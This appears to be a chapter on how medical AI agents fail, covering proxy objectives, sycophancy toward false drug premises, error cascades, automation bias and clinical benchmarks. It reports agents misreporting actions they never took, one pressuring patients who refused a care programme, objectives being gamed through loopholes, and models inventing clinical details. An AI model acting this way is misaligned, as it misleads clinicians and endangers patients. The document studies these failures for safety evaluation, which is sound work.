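The researchers later developed a corrected version that was fairer and more accurate. Other researchers have since built AEquity, a tool to help choose a better target before a model is trained. They tested it on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, with three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. Counting chronic conditions is closer to the programme's purpose, but it could still underestimate the needs of people with undiagnosed illnesses, so developers would have to check that target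 too.

### The AI Clinician

One way to avoid bad proxies is to reward the outcome itself. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues did this in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Their system used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program searches for the choices that produce the most total reward over a series of decisions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not.

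The researchers trained the system on records of adults with sepsis at one American teaching hospital, dividing the records into four-hour steps. They used 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory values, to assign the patient to one of 750 states at each step. The treatment was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The system used the way patients had moved between states to work out which treatment gave the best chance of survival in each state.

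The researchers built 500 versions, kept the one with the highest value by a cautious estimate, and tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. On a scale from −100 to 100, they estimated its value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors gave them 17% of the time. Doctors did not treat any patients on its advice, so both values come from old records.

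Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the published results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. They blamed the scoring method, *importance sampling*, which judges a new policy mainly by the patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends.

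In an invented example, doctors treat 100 patients, and each patient scores 100 for surviving or −100 for dying. Eighty are mildly ill, get no drugs and survive. Twenty are severely ill and get drugs, and 10 of them die. The doctors' average score is 80. A policy of never giving drugs matches the doctors' decisions only in the 80 mild cases. Its score is estimated from those patients, who all survived, so the estimate is 100. If the policy were used on everyone and all 20 severely ill patients died, its real score would be 60.

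In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the score of a no-drug policy reflects only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressors than the doctors gave and so is nothing like a no-drug policy. The higher vasopressor use shows that the system wasn't simply withholding treatment, but it doesn't rule out a milder version of the same bias, in which the system gets credit for easy cases and its advice on hard ones goes largely untested. The researchers also chose the version with the highest estimated value out of 500, which could add to the problem, since a version may rank first partly because its estimate is too high.

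Jeter and colleagues also criticised the reward. Fluids and vasopressors correct low blood pressure within minutes or hours, so a system rewarded only for survival at 90 days may never learn to use them for that purpose. Jeter's team built their own version of the system using data from 5,366 patients and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended target for hours while the system advised no treatment.

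Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients, and that trials had found that improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can reduce long-term survival. They also objected that the re-creation used a different model and included only patients who had received both treatments, and that a single patient is weak evidence.

Komorowski and colleagues seem to have the better argument about the reward. A bonus for normal blood pressure would be another proxy, and the pump shows how a proxy can go wrong. Survival isn't a complete objective either, since it gives the same +100 to someone who goes home well and someone who needs dialysis for life. Jeter and colleagues' criticism of the evaluation is more serious, because a good reward is of little use if nobody can tell which policy earns it.

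Komorowski and colleagues said their system was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment, and that it is very difficult to evaluate one treatment policy using records of patients treated under another. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* later tested a different reinforcement learning method on patients with sepsis. Changing the reward significantly altered the treatment it learned, but so did changing the length of the time steps or the random numbers used to start training. A strange recommendation from such a system may therefore result from its objective or from other details of how it was trained.

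### Models that agree with a false premise

Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug. A patient who doesn't know this might ask a language model why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The model should correct the mistake, since someone who thinks they are different drugs could take both and get a double dose.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested five models with requests of this kind about 50 drugs in *When helpfulness backfires*. Earlier work had shown that the models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. Even so, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B did best, refusing 21.

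The models had the relevant fact, so more medical training data was not the obvious fix. Changing the instructions was enough to alter most models' behaviour. When the prompt included permission to refuse and a reminder to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason.

Chen and colleagues blame training that rewards models for being helpful. This is plausible because people often prefer answers that agree with them, and the training uses their approval as a proxy for a good answer. But the experiment didn't compare models before and after that training, so it doesn't prove that the training was the cause.

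Chen and colleagues also trained two of the models on 300 examples of illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples, GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate rose from 12% to 100%, and Llama3-8B's from 30% to 99%. But of 20 reasonable requests, GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and Llama3-8B with 12. The researchers call this a good balance because the models explained their refusals. Refusing a quarter of reasonable requests would probably be too many for a clinic, though 20 requests is a small test.

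These models are now old, and newer ones that reason before they answer may well do better. The problem matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent that accepts a patient's false belief could act on it.

### Agents that tune a classifier

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system at Massachusetts General Hospital that rewrites its own instructions. The system reads a clinical note and decides whether the patient has a certain symptom. One agent classifies the notes, others explain its errors, and others use the explanations to revise the instructions. The researchers ran this cycle seven times for each of three symptoms, with 200 notes for tuning and another 200 for checking the result.

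Over seven rounds, the system swung between finding every case of brain fog after COVID-19 in the second set of notes and finding none. In the two rounds when it found none, its accuracy was still 95% to 97%, because about 194 of the 200 notes didn't mention brain fog.

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), Massachusetts General Hospital's own summary, says that the system "discovered that it could boost its scores by becoming more conservative". The paper doesn't quite support this. The system was aiming for sensitivity and specificity targets, not accuracy, and it compared rounds by F1, a score that combines the share of true cases the system finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. A system that finds no cases has an F1 of 0, so always answering "no" would not have raised its score. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the collapse, but accuracy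 didn't cause it. A more likely cause is that each set had only about six positive notes, so the agents were revising the instructions to suit a handful of patients.

Better evidence of goal mismatch came when the researchers added a guiding agent, which directed the system to try another approach whenever its results stopped improving. For brain fog, the best F1 on the tuning notes reached 0.47, while F1 on the other notes fell to 0. The tuning score was a proxy for performance on new patients, and optimizing it further made that performance worse.

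A simpler remedy was to let all seven rounds finish and keep the one with the best tuning score.

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1 after round 1 | F1 after round 7 | Round chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 1 |

Cagan and colleagues report that this method prevented the collapse and beat a list of expert search terms by 331% on brain fog. But the list had flagged every note, so it was easy to beat. The method also chose round 1 for all three symptoms, so it discarded all the later tuning. They report that the damage was worst for rare symptoms, but it was greater for shortness of breath, the most common of the three, than for chest pain.

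### When people want different things

Suppose a drug lowers a patient's yearly risk of stroke from 3% to 2% but raises the risk of a serious bleed from 1% to 3%. These figures are invented, but many real choices about blood thinners involve the same trade-off. Taking the drug makes sense for a patient who considers a stroke more than twice as bad as a bleed.

One patient dreads disability and considers a stroke four times as bad as the harm the drug can cause, so she should take the drug. Another considers the two equally bad, so he shouldn't. Both understand the risks, and neither is making a mistake. An agent that used the average of their weights, 2.5, would give the drug to both, including the patient who shouldn't take it.

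Hospitals and payers also have a stake in the choice. A hospital may give more weight to a bleed next week, which counts in its own figures, than to a stroke in five years. A payer has to pay for the drug now, and the patient may have changed insurers by the time it prevents anything. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, one payer reported using algorithms in almost every part of its business, from care management to marketing and keeping its members. An algorithm that helps keep members may work as the payer intended and still be a bad way to decide who gets a nurse's visit.

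### Doctors follow proxies too

Doctors can also pursue goals that depart from good care. Komorowski and colleagues write that doctors commonly give too much fluid to improve a patient's blood pressure and urine output, which may harm the organs and reduce the chance of survival. Experienced clinicians often have to remind junior ones that "making the numbers look good" may not be the best treatment.

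A written objective has some advantages over a habit. Anyone with access can read it and argue about it, and changing it changes the behaviour of every copy of the system. Obermeyer and colleagues could show what was wrong with the cost algorithm partly because it had one definite target, whereas it would be much harder to find out what goals 1,000 doctors are implicitly pursuing.

But a doctor with a bad target usually has other goals too. If she noticed that a patient on heparin was in range only around each test, she would change the treatment, even though every reading looked good and nobody had told her to care about the hours in between. The pump would change the treatment only if its objective rewarded doing so. A program that learns by trial and error can also test thousands of strategies, including some that no doctor would think of, so it is more likely to find a loophole. It can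 then apply what it finds to many patients. The cost algorithm and others like it affected millions. An agent that makes more recommendations than a doctor could will also tend to make more harmful ones.

### Weights, limits and questions

Challen and colleagues recommend training systems on the harm done by missed diagnoses and false alarms, as well as on the right answers. Weighting errors by harm would correct the melanoma detector, and it made the pump select the safer of its two plans. It can't fix a bad measure, however. If the programme for complex patients had counted each wrongly excluded patient as 50 errors, it would still have selected patients by how expensive they were instead of how sick they were.

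Hard limits forbid certain actions whatever their score. Limiting changes in the pump's rate to 10% an hour would prevent it from delivering a large dose before each test, even if the developers hadn't foreseen that trick. The AI Clinician had a loose limit of this kind. It could choose only treatments that doctors had given fairly often, but in 237 of the 750 states, its preferred treatment was one that doctors had chosen no more than 5% of the time.

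A limit can be much broader. China banned automatically generated prescriptions in 2022 and requires an identifiable physician to take responsibility for each prescription, according to *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Any limit also blocks the action when it is right. A patient with a new clot may need a large dose of heparin immediately, so the pump would need a quick way to hand the decision to a doctor.

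Weights and limits don't determine whose values should count. The agent has to ask the patient who is choosing between a stroke and a bleed. It could usefully ask what he fears or wants to be able to do, since few people could answer "how many times worse is a stroke?" Asking wouldn't have stopped the pump from timing its doses, because the patient would have had no idea it was happening.

The agent also has to treat the patient's values differently from his beliefs. If he says he would rather risk a stroke than a bleed, that should change U. If he says acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, the agent should correct him. A model that has learned to agree with people may accept both statements.

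## How errors spread through a chain of actions and past human reviewers

An agent builds on the results of its earlier actions, so a mistake that would be one bad sentence in a chatbot's answer can become an order, a record entry and a dispensed drug before anyone checks it.

*One note in three* (2026) counts the errors of three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the note. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. The scribe's medication list instead contained nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Suppose that agents handle everything after that note:

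1. A renewal agent finds nifedipine on the list without a current prescription and sends one to the pharmacy.
2. The pharmacy dispenses it, and the dispensing record now shows that the patient takes nifedipine.
3. An agent preparing her next appointment infers that she has high blood pressure and adds the diagnosis to her record.
4. Another agent checks whether the prescription is appropriate. It finds a note, a dispensing record and a diagnosis that all agree.

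Only the scribe made the original mistake. The later agents may have good medical knowledge and sensible objectives, but they have no record that she takes ibuprofen. Correcting the note would no longer be enough, because two other entries now support the error.

### The arithmetic of twenty steps

If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, all twenty steps of a task succeed 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, this falls to 36%.

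| Reliability of each step | All 20 steps succeed | The same, if a check fixes 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 82% |

A check that fixes four errors in five therefore helps as much as raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99%.

The same calculation applies to the sentences of a clinical note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study of 12,999 sentences in which 1.47% of the content was hallucinated, meaning it had no basis in the original data. At that rate, a 30-sentence note has a 36% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Reviewers considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, so the chance of at least one serious hallucination is about 18%.

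But errors in a chain often have a common cause. Suppose an agent opens the wrong patient's record in 5% of tasks, which makes all twenty steps wrong, and otherwise makes no mistakes. Each step is still right 95% of the time, yet all twenty steps succeed in 95% of tasks, instead of the 36% expected if errors were independent. Both cases average one wrong step per task. With a common cause, though, the errors occur twenty at a time, and a check on any single step may miss them because that step fits the ones before it.

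An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, so a task with one mistake will tend to contain several. If 95% is the agent's reliability when its input is correct, the chance of finishing without any mistake is still 36%.

Checks work best before an irreversible action. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal directly with patients, the best agents confirmed the request, carried it out and then verified the result. They could also recover from problems, for instance by setting a pharmacy and resubmitting a failed refill. Weaker agents often acted before confirming, and patients responded with questions like "Wait, did you actually send that?"

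Some agents reported actions they had never taken. This can be harder to catch than a wrong prescription, which a pharmacist can question. If the agent never sent the order, the pharmacist has nothing to check, and the patient may go without the drug while believing it is on its way.

### Long administrative tasks

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulation of 20 healthcare applications. The 75 tasks involved requesting prior authorisation on behalf of a hospital, reviewing such requests for an insurer, and contacting patients to plan their care. The agents had a handbook of 1,290 documents. They couldn't change a step after submitting it or passing it on.

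The researchers tested 30 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, giving each three attempts at every task. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28.0% of its attempts. A person needs 21 steps per task on average. An agent taking that many steps would have the same completion rate if it were about 94% reliable at each step, assuming the steps were equally hard and errors were independent.

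Errors weren't independent across repeated attempts. If each attempt had a separate 28% chance of success, the agent would complete a task all three times only about 2% of the time. It did so for 14 of the 75 tasks (18.7%) and failed all three times on 46. Retrying a failed task would therefore succeed less than 28% of the time.

Recovery also depends on the software around the model. GLM-5.1 completed 18.7% of attempts in two of the software frameworks but 11.1% in DeepAgents, where one badly formed command could end the whole attempt.

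The agents did much worse with a queue of work. When two of them had to complete all 25 tasks of one kind in a single session, their average success rate was 3.8%. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline on shorter tasks, such as retrieving facts and calculating doses. A single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with five tasks to 16.6% with 80. When a coordinator gave each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%. Giving each patient's case to a separate agent therefore looks like a fairly simple way to limit the decline.

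Chen and colleagues classified all 5,886 failed attempts. The last column below is an interpretation of their categories using the four sources of failure.

| Category | Share | Typical failure | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | The agent saw the evidence but applied the criteria wrongly | A knowledge gap, or a fact it had but did not use |
| Workflow completion | 23.3% | It never took a required final action | None of the four |
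| Abstained or stuck | 15.6% | It ran out of time, repeated itself or refused to act | None of the four |
| Policy compliance | 13.2% | It misread the text of a rule | Missing context: it had the rule but did not use it correctly |
| Tool use | 10.7% | It sent a badly formed command | None of the four |
| Test software | 1.0% | Something other than the agent failed | None of the four |
| Hallucination | 0.8% | It invented something | Unclear |

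About half the failures were errors in carrying out the task, which better medical data or a better objective might not fix. Distribution shift may have caused some of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents' skills on long coding tasks don't transfer well to healthcare administration, but they didn't test this by training agents on administrative work.

In 337 failures, a patient refused to join a care programme, and the agent kept reframing and widening the offer until the patient said yes. This pattern looks like goal mismatch, because the agent moved the task forward while overriding what the patient wanted.

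The 28% figure has several weaknesses. An AI judge did part of the marking, and a second judge gave the best agent 21.8%. The researchers, led by the company Actava AI, have no full set of human results, so it is unclear how many tasks a trained employee would pass under the same strict marking. Newer models may also do better. Even so, a hospital could hardly let an agent with a success rate near 28% submit irreversible requests.

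### Intensive care and early interpretations

*RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can follow an intensive care patient over days or weeks. At each point, the agent sees the record so far and recommends up to five actions. For 930 half-hour windows from 94 patients, senior physicians used the whole record, including what happened later, to list the actions that would help and the "red flags", actions that could harm that particular patient. The harmful-recommendation rate is the share of the agent's recommendations that match a red flag, averaged over patients.

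The researchers also built an agent, ICU-Evo, that keeps structured notes of recent measurements, trends and critical events, along with a summary of the stay and hypotheses about how the patient differs from others. Using GPT-5.4, ICU-Evo scored 67.6% for finding helpful actions, compared with 48.0% for a system that retrieved five relevant windows from the record. But its harmful-recommendation rate was also higher, at 0.473 compared with 0.234 for the retrieval system.

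Shen and colleagues say that agents tend to recognise part of a syndrome and propose the whole standard treatment before ruling out reasons against it. In one case, a 55-year-old woman had a severe brain haemorrhage. The agent had noted that the pressure in her skull kept rising suddenly, and that she would need "aggressive, anticipatory" treatment with mannitol or concentrated salt solution. These draw water out of the brain, but they can also make the blood too concentrated. By day eight her sodium was already high, and the physicians considered further routine doses dangerous. The agent still recommended them, because it was following its earlier plan and its notes on trends contained nothing about sodium.

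This is a case of missing context, which the agent caused by leaving something out of its own notes. Any agent that summarises a long record to save space can make the same error.

The doubling of the harm rate is less certain than it looks. In Shen and colleagues' larger set of 11,862 windows, which an AI system had labelled, the rate was 0.096 for the retrieval system and 0.090 for ICU-Evo, so it didn't rise. The results by disease don't fit the headline figure either. ICU-Evo's rates were between 0.104 and 0.182 for the five largest disease groups, which include 82% of the patients. Even if every recommendation for the other patients had been harmful, the overall rate would be only about 0.30.

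The matching method may count some reasonable advice as harmful too. A program compares the wording of each recommendation with the red flags. One patient had a heart condition that kept his or her oxygen saturation permanently low, and the physicians warned against raising it above 95%. The agent advised a target of 88% to 92% and said to avoid giving too much oxygen, and the program counted this as a match. (The physicians did want oxygen only below 85% or if the patient had symptoms, so the advice wasn't perfect.)

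Shen and colleagues also conclude that agents hold on to early interpretations. As evidence, they report that removing the stored hypotheses raised the score for helpful actions from 52.6% to 60.1% when the agent used Qwen3-235B. But removing the trends, the critical events or the summary also raised the score, and removing the hypotheses lowered it when the agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The haemorrhage case shows that an old interpretation can mislead an agent, but these comparisons don't establish that stored hypotheses are the general cause.

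A lack of medical knowledge doesn't seem to be the agents' main problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed closely with the physicians when it could read the whole stay, including the outcome, and did much worse when it could see only the past. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since doctors at the bedside don't know the future either. The physicians judged that 5.2% of the real doctors' actions were potentially harmful.

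### The right code in the wrong record

Hospitals identify patients by several details so that a mistake in one will conflict with the others. The preprint *Clinical Agents Don’t Care* tested whether agents notice such conflicts.

The researchers gave each agent ten emergency department records from one patient and told it to copy the diagnosis code from each visit's header into the patient's record. The agent could write "UNKNOWN" if it was unsure. In some batches, they altered one visit by swapping in another patient's entire header, changing one digit of the record number, or changing the age. Six models made 1.2 million tool calls in total.

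GPT-4.1 flagged the swapped header in 17.4% of runs and never flagged the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4% of the swaps and under 1% of the smaller changes. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases. In most other cases, the agents copied the code without flagging a problem.

The researchers had planted the conflict, so it would be slightly misleading to say that the agents chose the wrong patient. The agents had the conflicting details but carried on without using them, which makes this a case of missing context. The instructions may have contributed, since an agent told to copy codes can do so without comparing identities. The abstract gives no results for people doing the same work, and some of these models are now old.

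Software could prevent much of this without a better model. A rule that compares the name, record number and date of birth before each write would catch every swapped header. The rule can't help if the identity was wrong from the start. *One note in three* describes a patient who gave his name as John Smith but appeared in the note as "a 32-year-old woman". None of the three scribes had a patient record to check against.

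### Agents that agree with each other

One way to catch errors is to have several agents discuss the case. If three independent reviewers are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If the second and third simply follow the first, the vote looks safer but is still right only 90% of the time.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined 14,400 cases in which several agents played roles such as radiologist and surgeon. The agents in each discussion ran on the same underlying model, so they had much the same knowledge gaps despite their different roles.

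In 98.42% of cases, at least one agent repeated an initial view when it should have re-examined the evidence. In 16.63%, an agent stated a finding that the case didn't support. One agent picked the right answer to a question about a pathology image but described a label in it as a surgical clamp. The other agents built on that description, and the group unanimously chose the wrong answer.

The agent that summarised the discussion gave more weight to a role than to the evidence in 35.30% of first-round summaries, 63.23% in the second round and 68.75% in the third. Cases that needed a third round were probably harder, so this doesn't prove that more discussion made the agents worse. In 5.11% of all cases, the group overruled an agent that had the correct answer.

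These rates are approximate because another AI system did the auditing. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the failures it reported and disagreed with 48 of them. The cases were benchmark questions, and the agents couldn't order tests or write to records.

More agents can still help if they do different work. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* (Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-agent system that raised accuracy in interpreting nerve and muscle tests from 62.6% to 92.2%. One of the agents validated the data. The review rated every study it included as having a high risk of bias, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But an agent that checks the original measurements can find an error that an agent reading only the discussion would miss.

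### Why human review misses errors

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking for contrary evidence. A doctor may act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Qazi and colleagues tested the first of these in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). The 44 physicians, all from Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

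If the faulty advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the unadjusted drop in those cases was about 23 points. No group worked without AI, so some of the drop may come from losing correct help and some from being misled. The trial still shows that trained physicians with time to think did not reliably correct the errors.

Accurate systems can make this problem worse. Suppose an agent makes errors in 5% of cases and an attentive reviewer catches 90% of them, so errors get through in 0.5% of cases. The agent's error rate is then reduced to 1%. The reviewer now sees 99 good decisions for every bad one, pays less attention and catches only half of the errors, so they still get through in 0.5% of cases. These figures are invented, but they show how a hospital could buy an agent that makes one-fifth as many errors and end up no safer.

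Clinicians also have too much to review. If an agent handles 2,000 renewals a day, spending two minutes on each would take a clinician about 67 hours. If the hospital checks a random 100 of the 2,000 and the agent has made 20 errors, reviewers would see one of them on average. Checking the riskiest cases instead would find more errors, provided the agent or another system can identify those cases.

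A reviewer who looks only quickly at the final answer can also miss a bad process. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited. A reviewer who relied on those verdicts would have wrongly judged the agent safe to use on the next patient.

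Review can fail even when the reviewer spots the error. In July 2025, Fortune reported that an AI-generated summary had falsely listed a patient of a London GP practice as having type 2 diabetes and suspected heart disease. The National Health Service (NHS) then invited him to a diabetes screening. Annie, a tool from Anima Health, wrote the summary, which also included an invented hospital address on "Care Road" in "Health City". According to an NHS representative, a member of staff had noticed the mistake and begun to correct it, but was distracted and saved the original version.

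The NHS representative called this a one-off human error. That describes the last step accurately, but the AI had invented the diagnosis, and the software let someone save the uncorrected version. The screening service then acted on the record as it would on any other. The published account doesn't make clear why the tool invented a diagnosis, so assigning the case to one of the four sources would be a guess. More training in spotting errors wouldn't have helped, since the employee had already spotted this one. A system that kept the draft out of the record until somebody had confirmed each new diagnosis might have helped.

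Human review still has value. Gorenshtein and colleagues cite a study of nerve and muscle test reports in which the AI alone scored 0.70 for quality, while a physician working with the AI scored 0.94. The physician improved the AI's reports, but a physician working without AI, which is the usual practice, also scored 0.94.

### An assistant that checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, clinicians instead saw the patients and made the decisions, while a tool called AI Consult checked their notes, diagnoses and treatments for mistakes. It interrupted only when it found a possible problem, and the clinician decided what to do about it.

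*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics by whether the clinician had access to an AI decision support tool. In the sample of visits whose records independent physicians rated, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Because these results come from real patients in routine care, they are unusually good evidence against the view that AI advice mostly misleads clinicians.

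One limit of the study is that OpenAI, whose model the tool used, carried it out with Penda. The main results are counts of errors in care, and the study didn't find a significant improvement in how patients felt afterwards. The researchers say the benefit depended on actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so a clinic that merely installed it might benefit less.

The Penda results don't show that a clinician can safely supervise an agent, because clinicians there examined the patient before the AI commented. A mistake therefore usually had to get past two separate judgements, and if AI Consult missed a problem, the patient received roughly the care they would have had anyway. When an agent acts first, an error the reviewer misses goes straight into the patient's treatment. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary has no independent view of the patient to compare it with. Getting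 one means going back to the record or talking to the patient, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

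## Tests that can find these failures before deployment

Reviewers miss some of an agent's errors, so a hospital needs to find as many as it can before the agent treats anyone. The table lists five kinds of test, from least to most realistic.

| Test | How it works | What it can expose | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The model answers fixed questions with agreed answers | Knowledge gaps | Missing context, because the question supplies the facts; goal mismatch |
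| Simulated patients | Another model plays the patient and reveals facts when asked | Failure to ask for a fact | How real patients talk; shift at a particular hospital |
| Sandboxed record | The agent orders, books and prescribes in a closed copy of a clinical system | Facts it didn't look up; actions it got wrong or never took | What the treatment does to the patient |
| Stress tests | Testers change one feature of a case and see whether the decision changes | Any of the four failures | Hazards nobody thought of; how often a hazard occurs |
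| Silent trial | The system runs on live cases, but nobody acts on its outputs | Distribution shift; data that never reach the system | How staff react to it; the effects of its own actions |

### Exam questions

Exam questions are an inexpensive and reasonable way to look for knowledge gaps, especially if developers report results for each specialty. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 public sets of medical tasks. The models averaged 78% on MedQA, the standard exam set, but only about 24% on MedXpertQA, which has much harder questions. The leading models have largely mastered MultiMedQA, an older collection, so it is no longer much use for comparing them.

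The scores also depend on factors unrelated to medicine. Some models, mostly small ones, changed their answers when the researchers changed the order of the options. In early runs, the marking software rejected correct answers because they were in an unexpected format.

A more basic problem is that whoever wrote the question has already decided which facts matter. A question about a patient on heparin who has just hit his head can show whether a model identifies the injury as making bleeding more dangerous, but not whether information about the fall would have reached the heparin pump.

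### Simulated patients

AgentClinic hides the facts so that the model has to find them. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentClinic*, convert an exam question into a consultation as follows:

1. A language model splits the question into the patient's history and symptoms, the examination and test results, and the correct diagnosis. The researchers check each case by hand.
2. The model being tested plays the doctor. It receives a goal but none of these facts.
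3. A second model plays the patient and answers the doctor's questions. A third returns a test result when the doctor orders the test.
4. The doctor has 20 turns in which to name the disease, and a fourth model compares the answer with the correct one.

This made the same cases much harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% correctly, GPT-4 51.6% and Llama 2 only 4.5%. A model's accuracy could fall to less than a tenth of its score on the original questions. Doing well on those questions was only weak evidence that a model would do well in the consultation. On cases built from real hospital records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 42.9% correctly.

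The researchers read a sample of GPT-4's conversations and found that the model had uncovered 67% of the relevant facts. It uncovered 72% when its diagnosis was right and 63% when its diagnosis was wrong. The difference is fairly small, so missing facts probably explain only part of the drop in accuracy. The model also had to name the disease itself instead of choosing from a list.

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 25% to 52% when it had 20 turns to ask questions instead of 10, but fell to 43% with 30 turns, perhaps because long conversations are harder for a model to process.

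The simulation may also cause some of the errors. Three physicians working under the same conditions averaged 54%, with a very wide spread. GPT-4's accuracy as the doctor fell from 52% to 48% on the same cases when GPT-3.5 played the patient. Schmidgall and colleagues therefore recommend testing each agent with several different simulated patients.

The models in that study are now old. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on the same consultations. The best agent, Llama-4 with added tools and medical instructions, scored 60.3%. Llama-4 alone scored 51.4%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

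GPT-4.1 scored only 1.4% on the test, even though it beat Llama-4 on a set of difficult written questions. A lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the low score. In a version of the test with medical images, GPT-4.1 used up all its turns without giving a diagnosis in more than 90% of cases. A hospital that looked only at the score would not know whether the model lacked medical knowledge or ran out of turns.

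Simulated patients also answer more predictably than real ones. *MeDxAgent* (2026), which introduces a similar test with 4,421 cases, acknowledges that its patients answer strictly from the case description and say "I don't know" to everything else. Real patients often guess, misremember or change the subject. These tests are therefore better at showing that an agent failed to ask a question than at showing how well it would handle a real patient's answer.

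### PatientAgentBench

A sandbox lets the agent take actions as well as produce text, so testers can compare its account of what it did with a log of its actions.

*PatientAgentBench*, from a team at Amazon, combines a sandbox with simulated patients. Each of ten models held 1,200 conversations and could use 15 tools to book appointments, request prescriptions, contact doctors and update the patient's details. Each patient had a health record, a reason for getting in touch and a personality, such as anxious or terse. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also each graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and an average of 3 was a pass.

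| Model | Passed on clinical safety | Passed on triage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80% | 46% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 56% | 32% |

The best agents passed 97% to 99% of conversations on clinical safety. The researchers write that the weakest, Qwen3-Next-80B, failed about one in six. But 44% of its conversations fell short of a pass, so the one-in-six figure apparently includes only those given the lowest grade.

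The most common safety failure was not giving a suicidal patient a crisis line number. The weakest agents also invented clinical information, including doctors' credentials, pharmacy details and clinical trials with fake reference numbers.

The triage results are more worrying for the strong models. Nearly all the agents recognised obvious emergencies, but they often processed a routine request, such as a refill, without asking how the patient was doing. The judges could see the patient's whole story, so they could tell when the agent had missed something by not asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of conversations on safety but only 36% on triage, so a hospital that looked only at the safety figure would have missed the model's main weakness.

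The two models used as judges also had the highest overall scores, so their grading may have been biased. The researchers hid the models' names from the judges and had clinicians grade 75 of the conversations. On safety, the judges were within one point of the clinicians 79% of the time and were stricter on average. This suggests the judges weren't too lenient overall, but one point can separate a pass from a fail, and the comparison doesn't show whether each judge favoured its own answers.

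Other sandboxes test different work, such as the insurance requests in χ-Bench and the intensive care records in RealICU.

### MIRA in a simulated emergency department

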